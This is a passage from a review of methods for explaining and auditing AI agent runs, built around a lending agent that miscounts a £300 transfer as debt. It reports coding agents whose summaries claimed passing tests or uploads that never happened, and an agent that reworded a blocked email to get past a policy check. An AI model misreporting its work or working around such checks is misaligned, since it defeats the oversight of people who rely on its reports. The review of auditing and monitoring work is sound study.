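Most of these tools are meant for engineers. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, instead set out to explain runs to the people who use agents. Their method first breaks the user's goal into separately checkable requirements. At every step, a language model judges whether the agent, in its next action, treats a requirement as settled, and searches the log for evidence that settles it. The model must cite specific log entries, and fixed rules discard any claim that doesn't cite a suitable one.

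The method distinguishes external evidence, which tools returned, from internal evidence, which the agent wrote in its notes or typed into a tool. Another set of fixed rules compares the evidence with the agent's behaviour and gives each requirement one of eight labels. Four indicate a mismatch. "Ungrounded" means the agent treated something as settled without evidence, and the other three mean it had evidence but did not act on it. A language model then writes a plain explanation from this structured report.

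In the loan case, one requirement would be to establish that the £300 is a debt repayment. The agent treats this as settled when it sends £1,150 to the calculator. The bank statements show a transfer to a private individual but not its purpose, so there is no external evidence. If the agent wrote nothing about the transfer, there is no internal evidence either, and the label is "Ungrounded". The loan officer could then identify the mistake by reading that the agent counted £300 as debt although nothing in the log established this.

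A confident note by the agent could hide the same mistake. If the agent had written "this is a loan repayment", the method might classify the note as internal evidence and change the label to "Self Grounded", which does not count as a mismatch. Vineis and colleagues do not claim to test whether an agent's beliefs are true. A lender using their labels should treat "Self Grounded" as a warning whenever the fact can only come from outside the agent.

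The researchers applied the method to 548 runs in which three kinds of agent answered research questions. For 32 of the runs, a person built a structured report directly from the log to serve as a reference. The researchers compared these references with two sets of reports, one from their method, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and one from asking the same model to fill in the whole report at once. Their method scored 0.816 for fidelity, the share of entries that matched the reference, and the direct request scored 0.061.

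The scoring counted a whole entry as wrong if it had a single wrong detail, such as a pointer to the wrong piece of evidence, so a score of 0.061 doesn't mean that 94% of the statements in those reports were false. Flash-Lite is also a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might fill in the report much better. Still, the comparison shows that breaking the work into small steps with fixed checks can make a weak model far more reliable.

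The researchers also asked people and a second language model to rate the plain explanations. The table gives the share that each rated good overall:

| How the explanation was made | Explanations | Rated good by people | Rated good by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a report built by the full method | 32 | 97% | 91% |
| From a report that the model filled in at once | 31 | 55% | 68% |
| By asking the model to explain the log directly | 23 | 22% | 83% |

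The last row matters most for a lender, because asking a model to explain a log is the obvious approach. People rated 22% of these explanations good, while the model rated 83% good. (An appendix reports that people rated 31% of direct explanations good, apparently from a slightly larger set.) Across all three kinds, people rated 33 explanations poor, and the model gave only 11 of them the same rating. A lender using such a model for quality control would approve many explanations that a careful reader would reject.

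The model did much better when it could check the explanations against the structured report from the full method, identifying 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the log. But the human evaluation covered only 12 questions and did not test whether the explanations helped anyone catch an agent's mistake.

### Checking an agent's own account of its work

People who use agents often read only the agent's final summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven.

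That figure understates how much the summaries covered, because the researchers matched each claim in a summary to at most one action. A typical summary made four claims about a session with 59 actions, so it could cover at most about 7% of them. The claim "I read all the bank statements" would count as covering one action even if it accurately described twenty.

Their results on plans are more informative. They sorted the steps in each agent's plan, log and summary into six types, such as reading and writing, then compared the sequences. When an agent had followed its plan, its summary tended to match the log more closely than the plan, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more the summary resembled the plan. An agent that planned to verify every payment but skipped this step might therefore write a summary suggesting it had verified them.

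Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files, and another reported uploading changes that it had not uploaded. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 such claims, the model rated 67% as supported by the log, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36%. The model accepted too many claims, as did the model in the study by Vineis and colleagues. Because the sample covered only these harder claims, 36% is not an estimate for summaries in general.

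*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool for checking such claims. The tool copies the records of a session without interpreting them. A language model then groups the records into actions, files and phases of work, and connects them with labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer starts from a claim and follows the links backwards. In the loan case, the reviewer would trace the claim that repayments are 46% of income to the calculator's result, then to the £1,150, then to the bank statements, and would find no "checked by" link for the £300.

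The evidence for LEDGER consists of two case studies. In the first, an agent analysed air-quality measurements. Its first script crashed, and LEDGER linked the final report to the crash, the repair, the successful rerun and the resulting tables. In the second, an agent added a function to a software library. After its code passed a first round of tests, the agent noticed an unhandled case, fixed it and tested again. In its final message, the agent mentioned a single passing test run, while the graph showed which behaviour each run had covered.

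Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the links were correct or whether they helped reviewers. They warn that the language model can group records wrongly or choose the wrong link, so LEDGER keeps the original records available. A missing "checked by" link could mean that nobody checked the £300, or that the language model overlooked the check.

### Whether people find more mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, with 12 participants in each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent browsed the web and displayed a running description of its steps, with screenshots.

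In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only half of the participants in those attempts noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a run. Participants rejected 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The lending agent's process would also look reasonable in a flowchart, because reading statements, adding up debts and applying the cap are the right steps in the right order.

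For the final study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the detailed record. Participants who correctly rejected an answer took an average of 230 seconds with this new design, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, which could easily be chance. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

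The design may have contributed to this false confidence by showing a green tick beside every requirement the agent reported as met, even when the agent was mistaken. The list of assumptions seems more promising for lending, because an entry such as "Assumed that the £300 monthly transfer is a debt" would give the loan officer something specific to question. Participants also wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed actions tends to leave out.

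### What a log cannot show

None of these methods can identify what inside the model caused a choice. Suppose one model counts every regular transfer to a private individual as debt, while another does so only for applicants of a certain religion. On this applicant's file, both could produce exactly the same log, including the reasoning trace. The lender could change her religion in the file and rerun the agent many times. These new runs would show how the model tends to behave, but the lender would still have to infer what happened in the original run.

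Logs can also be incomplete, and several of these methods draw conclusions from missing entries. The label "ungrounded" is applied when the log contains no evidence, so it would be wrong if the agent had read a note from a colleague through a channel that the software did not record. Kim and colleagues found that their recording software might miss some tool calls, so LEDGER keeps a separate copy of the session and marks records that it doesn't recognise. Vineis and colleagues got their lowest fidelity score, 0.644, on a public set of runs whose logs contained no explicit calls to outside tools, though those runs also differed from the others in other ways.

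Log entries may also be wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent had added three items to the basket for a food order, according to the record displayed to the participant. The participant believed this, but the basket on the website contained only two. A record of the website's response would have been better evidence than the agent's description of its own action.

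Some facts never reach the system, so even a perfect log of the lending agent's run would not record what the £300 was for. But an explanation based on that log could show the applicant what the agent had assumed, and she could then correct it.

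## What an agent must record for its decisions to be audited

A lender could also defend a refusal by showing that it followed a proper procedure, without explaining its model. It could do this with records that let an outsider reconstruct what happened and check it against the rules.

### Checking a procedure without publishing it

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Accountable Algorithms*, in response to legal scholars who wanted organisations to disclose how their automated systems work. Kroll and colleagues thought disclosure was often insufficient or harmful. A reader can learn little about a machine-learning system from its source code, because the decision rule comes from the data. Publishing the signs of tax fraud that trigger an audit would help people avoid one. And even if a lender published its rule, a refused applicant could still wonder whether the lender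 had applied it to her.

They proposed that organisations prove "procedural regularity" instead, which has four parts:

- The organisation uses the same policy for every decision.
- It fixes and records the policy before it knows whose cases it will decide.
- A reviewer who has the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- If the process involves chance, no interested party controls the random values.

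An organisation can prove much of this while keeping its policy secret, mainly by using a cryptographic commitment. A lender, for example, runs a calculation on its policy file that produces a short code and an opening key, then publishes the code. Nobody can work out the policy from the code, and the lender cannot later produce a different policy that fits it. If a court orders the lender to hand over the policy and the key, it can confirm that the policy has not changed since the code was published.

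A second tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the lender prove facts about its records without revealing them. The lender publishes cryptographic commitments to its policy, one applicant's data and the decision, then proves that applying the policy to the data gives that decision. It can also prove facts about the policy, such as that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed.

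Randomness makes these tools harder to use on the lending agent. If the agent counts the gift as a debt in only some runs, a lender that wanted to refuse the applicant could rerun the agent until it did so. Kroll and colleagues propose that software compute all its random values from one recorded starting number, called a seed, so that a reviewer can replay the run. Part of the seed should come from outside the lender, such as a number the applicant writes on her form. But a lender that rents its model from another company may be unable to set the seed or keep the same version available. Zero-knowledge proofs for a large language model would also be demanding, and Kroll and colleagues accept that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. The lender could more easily commit to its written policy, its instructions to the agent and the data from each run.

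### Auditing how a company builds a system

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an audit of the process of building a system rather than of single decisions. A company's own staff would carry it out before launch, in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents. They took the idea partly from medical device makers, who must keep a "design history file" showing how they developed and checked a product.

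For a lending agent, the auditors would first ask whom it could harm. Next they would list the people who built it and the ways it might fail, such as counting gifts as debts. They would then gather the existing documents and decide what to test. The company could drop the product if the risks outweighed the benefits.

Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model, while outsiders often see only its outputs. But internal auditors are employees who report mainly to their own company. When documents are missing, Raji and colleagues would sometimes let auditors write them or have the product team do so. This may improve the product, but a document written afterwards for the audit is, like a post-hoc explanation, weak evidence of what the team was thinking at the time.

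The refused applicant needs to know what the agent did with her bank statements, but even an excellent audit of this kind would show only how carefully the lender had prepared.

### Five conditions for auditing a run

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach about a particular run. A defensible verdict identifies an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part of the verdict has its own condition:

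| Condition | What the lender's records need |
|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | The £1,150 that went into the calculator and the 46% that came out |
| Coverage of the whole run | Failed attempts, retries and approvals, as well as the final letter |
| Policies that can be checked | Every fact on which the lender's rules depend |
| Traceable responsibility | The chain from the person who started the run, through the agent, to each tool and outside service |
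| Protected evidence | A way to detect later changes |

A log can include every action and still fail the first condition. Suppose four actions matter in the loan run, and an auditor needs five facts about each: the tool, input, output, caller and time. If the log records only the tool and time for each of the four actions, its coverage of actions is 100% but its fidelity is 40%.

The second condition matters because an agent's final action may not reveal problems earlier in the run. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, an agent sends an email that a person had approved, but the log omits an earlier attempt. A policy check had blocked that attempt, and the agent then changed the wording and tried again. An auditor who sees only the approved email cannot tell whether the agent worked properly or found a way around the check.

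Nian and colleagues treat an agent as auditable if its records reach a minimum score on each condition. They don't suggest minimums, so a lender is free to set them low.

### The missing approval field

Suppose the lender requires a loan officer to approve every refusal before the agent sends it. The log records the input, output and time of every tool call, but has no field for approvals. An auditor can see that the agent sent a refusal letter at 14:32. The officer may have approved it at 14:30 in another program, or nobody may have approved it, so the auditor cannot tell whether the lender followed its policy.

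Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of facts needed to check a policy π, and let R be all the facts that an auditor can recover from the relevant entries in the log L. Then

if F contains a fact that is not in R, π(L) = ⊥,

where ⊥ means "undecidable from this record". Here F includes the officer's approval and R does not. If the log grew from fifty entries to fifty million in the same format, R would still not include the approval.

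The proof takes a few lines because it defines a policy as decidable only if the record contains every required fact. This definition is slightly too strict. If the policy also allows refusals only when repayments exceed 40% of income, and the log shows 34%, the auditor can find a violation without knowing whether anyone approved the letter.

A lender should write down its rules before it chooses a log format. An auditor can treat a missing approval as evidence that nobody approved a refusal only if the log has a field for approvals. The AI Act's logging duty does not specifically require a credit agent's log to include approvals, so a lender could easily overlook this field.

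An approval in the log doesn't show that the officer read the file. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue as a typical problem of agents that work under human supervision. The log could at least record which documents the officer opened and for how long, though such monitoring would be intrusive.

### Hash chains and signatures

A log is poor evidence against the company that keeps it if the company can edit it. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that software computes from text. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different hash, and finding a second text with the same hash is practically impossible.

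In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. Suppose someone at the lender changes the £1,150 in entry 3 to £1,250. The hash of entry 3 no longer matches, and if they replace it, the hash of entry 4 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An auditor can find the break by recomputing the chain.

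But a lender with full control of its log could alter entry 3, recompute every later hash and present a chain with no breaks. It could also delete the last few entries, since the shorter chain would still pass the test.

Nian and colleagues rank digital signatures above plain hash chains. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Signing log entries prevents outsiders and employees without the key from forging them, but a lender that holds the key can still do so.

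The lender therefore has to give an outsider evidence of the log's contents while the run is still recent. It could send the latest hash every hour to a timestamping service, or to a neutral organisation that keeps records for several companies. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) suggest both in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. Once an outsider holds the hash, the lender can't rewrite the earlier entries undetected. Signing the log later doesn't give this assurance, because somebody may already have altered it.

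These measures do not make an entry true, because software can sign a false statement that an officer approved the refusal as easily as a true one. The lender may also refuse to produce the records behind a published hash. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authorities could then punish the lender and assume that the missing records would count against it, much as US courts can when a party destroys evidence. This works only if somebody has the power to demand the records.

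### How good the evidence is

Nian and colleagues support their case with three tools they built. One of them, Aegis, intercepts each tool call an agent makes, checks it against the operator's policies, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the whole interception, including the signing, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay does not justify a lender keeping poor records.

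False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks the researchers selected, but it also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If a lending agent made ten calls per application and each had the same chance of being wrongly flagged, about 11% of applications would have at least one false alarm.

The evidence that existing agents cannot be audited is weaker. A second tool scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security faults, 64% of them involving tools that accept a model's input without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that insecure software is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan did not measure whether the projects logged their actions, retries or approvals, and a project with many such faults could still keep an excellent log.

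The count of 617 may also be too high. A later version of the same scanner reported 680 faults in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, but automatic sorting classed 615 of them as probable false alarms. Most of those 615 reflected deliberate choices in OpenClaw's design, so the other six projects may not have the same share of false alarms.

The third tool is for cases where several agents wrote a text together and the log is gone. It hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can use to identify which agent wrote each part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. It cannot check whether anyone followed a policy or restore altered records.

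Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not taken a working system through a complete audit, and this kind of gap is common. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and concluded that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring how well they work.

### The history of the system

Ojewale and colleagues discuss records of what happened before the run. In their main example, an imaginary bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that turns out to be unsuitable. The bank must find out which version of the model the customer used, what instructions the model had and who approved them. At many organisations this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and engineers' tools.

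Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail is a single hash-chained log. Software adds entries for events such as the start of a training run or a change of instructions, and people must enter their reasons when they approve a release or waive a normal safeguard. The researchers wrote a small open-source program to show that this is feasible, but they leave the question of how auditors would use such a trail to later studies.

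Nian and colleagues point out that this trail covers the life of a model and not the steps of an agent's run. The lender needs a record of both. Suppose that a week before the refusal, an engineer told the agent to treat regular transfers to individuals as debts. An auditor could find the £300 in the log of the run but might not realise that the instruction was new. The audit trail would show when the instruction changed and who approved the change, and the lender could then look for other applicants it had affected. Ojewale and colleagues state that their trail records the order of events but not their causes, so the timing alone would not prove that the instruction caused the mistake.

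Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that do establish causes, so that people can divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to a harm. They measure the contribution of a party p as

κ = Pr(harm | actual run) − Pr(harm | the same run without p's relevant choices).

Suppose the lender reruns the agent many times and it wrongly refuses the applicant in 60% of runs. The rate falls to 20% with the old instructions and to 40% with a different supplier's tool for reading bank statements. The lender wrote the new instructions, so its contribution is 0.4, and the original tool's supplier has a contribution of 0.2. Under Hu and colleagues' rules, only parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm are responsible, and they share responsibility in proportion to their contributions. Any remaining responsibility belongs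 to institutions such as regulators and standards bodies.

These rules don't give a single answer. If both parties could have foreseen the mistake, the lender could bear two-thirds of the responsibility and the supplier one-third, or the lender could bear 40%, the supplier 20% and institutions 40%. Both divisions add up to 100% and give the lender twice the supplier's share, so somebody still has to decide how much to assign to institutions.

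Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from the early steps of a run whether an agent would fail, and on four sets of tasks the monitors did much better than chance. In a worked example, the monitor flagged a web agent's poorly chosen search as a warning sign. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the responsibility to the developer of an add-on, for not limiting what the agent could search for. But the monitor had only learned that such searches often come before failures, and nobody reran the task with a different add-on to see whether the agent would still fail. The results support using monitors to stop a run early, but not to assign blame.

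### When the records show compliance

An agent can follow every recorded rule and still reach an unjust result. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a policy good. Michigan's unemployment agency, for instance, averaged many claimants' wages in the same wrong way. Similarly, even if the loan agent's records met all five of Nian and colleagues' conditions, an auditor checking the 40% cap would find that the agent had complied, because its figure was 46%.

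Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that software can check mechanically, but deciding whether a transfer to a sister is a debt takes judgement. A lender can replace some of that judgement with a stricter rule, such as counting a payment as debt only if the credit bureau lists it or the applicant confirms it. Violations would then be visible in the log. But the lender may not think of such a rule until an applicant complains.

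Complaints miss some problems, because people who benefit from an error have no reason to complain, and one person's file rarely shows discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than from the code. Technical safeguards therefore can't guarantee fair outcomes, and organisations have to check how their decisions affect different groups. Good records make this easier by giving the auditor a complete set of decisions to compare.

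Detailed records also put people's privacy at risk. The applicant's bank statements name her sister, who is not an applicant herself. Nian and colleagues admit that full records conflict with the GDPR's principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, but do not work out a solution. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agents' records, lists auditing that respects privacy among the field's open problems.

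The program by Ojewale and colleagues stores hashes of requests and responses instead of the full text. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a bank statement is the original, but not to find the £300 in it. A sensible compromise is to keep the statements in a separate store that few people are authorised to read, and put only their hashes in the chain. The lender can then delete the statements without breaking the chain. Nobody can reconstruct the decision once they are deleted, so the lender should keep them at least until the time for complaints has passed.

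### Which purposes still need an explanation

An audit and an explanation serve the purposes of explainable AI to different degrees:

| Purpose | What an audit can provide | What still needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Evidence of how often past decisions followed the rules | Reasons to accept or overrule this decision |
| Finding errors | The step at which the £300 became a debt | Why the model read it that way |
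| Fairness | A complete set of decisions to compare | How a factor such as religion influenced them |
| Accountability | Who approved what, and when | The lender's reasons for its policy |
| Recourse | The payments the applicant can dispute | What she could change to be approved |
| Scientific insight | Confirmation of which data and model produced a result | What the model has learned about the world |

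Audits help most with accountability. For example, a regulator can establish that nobody approved a loan refusal, and penalise the lender, without knowing the model's internal calculations.

The information an applicant needs for recourse depends on whether the refusal was correct. This applicant mainly needs the list of payments. If all her debts were genuine, the same records would only show that the lender had followed its policy, and she would need a counterfactual explanation of what would have changed the decision. The lender could compute that explanation from the records, but would still have to give it to her. A certificate that the lender had passed an audit would not meet its legal duty to give her reasons.

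The loan officer has to judge a refusal before the letter goes out and doesn't have the weeks an auditor can take to examine it, so the officer needs a short list of the agent's assumptions.

An audit is little help for scientific insight. If a hospital's model could detect a disease earlier than doctors can, an auditor could confirm that the hospital had used the approved version on the right scans, but doctors who wanted to learn the early sign themselves would need an explanation of what the model had found in those scans.
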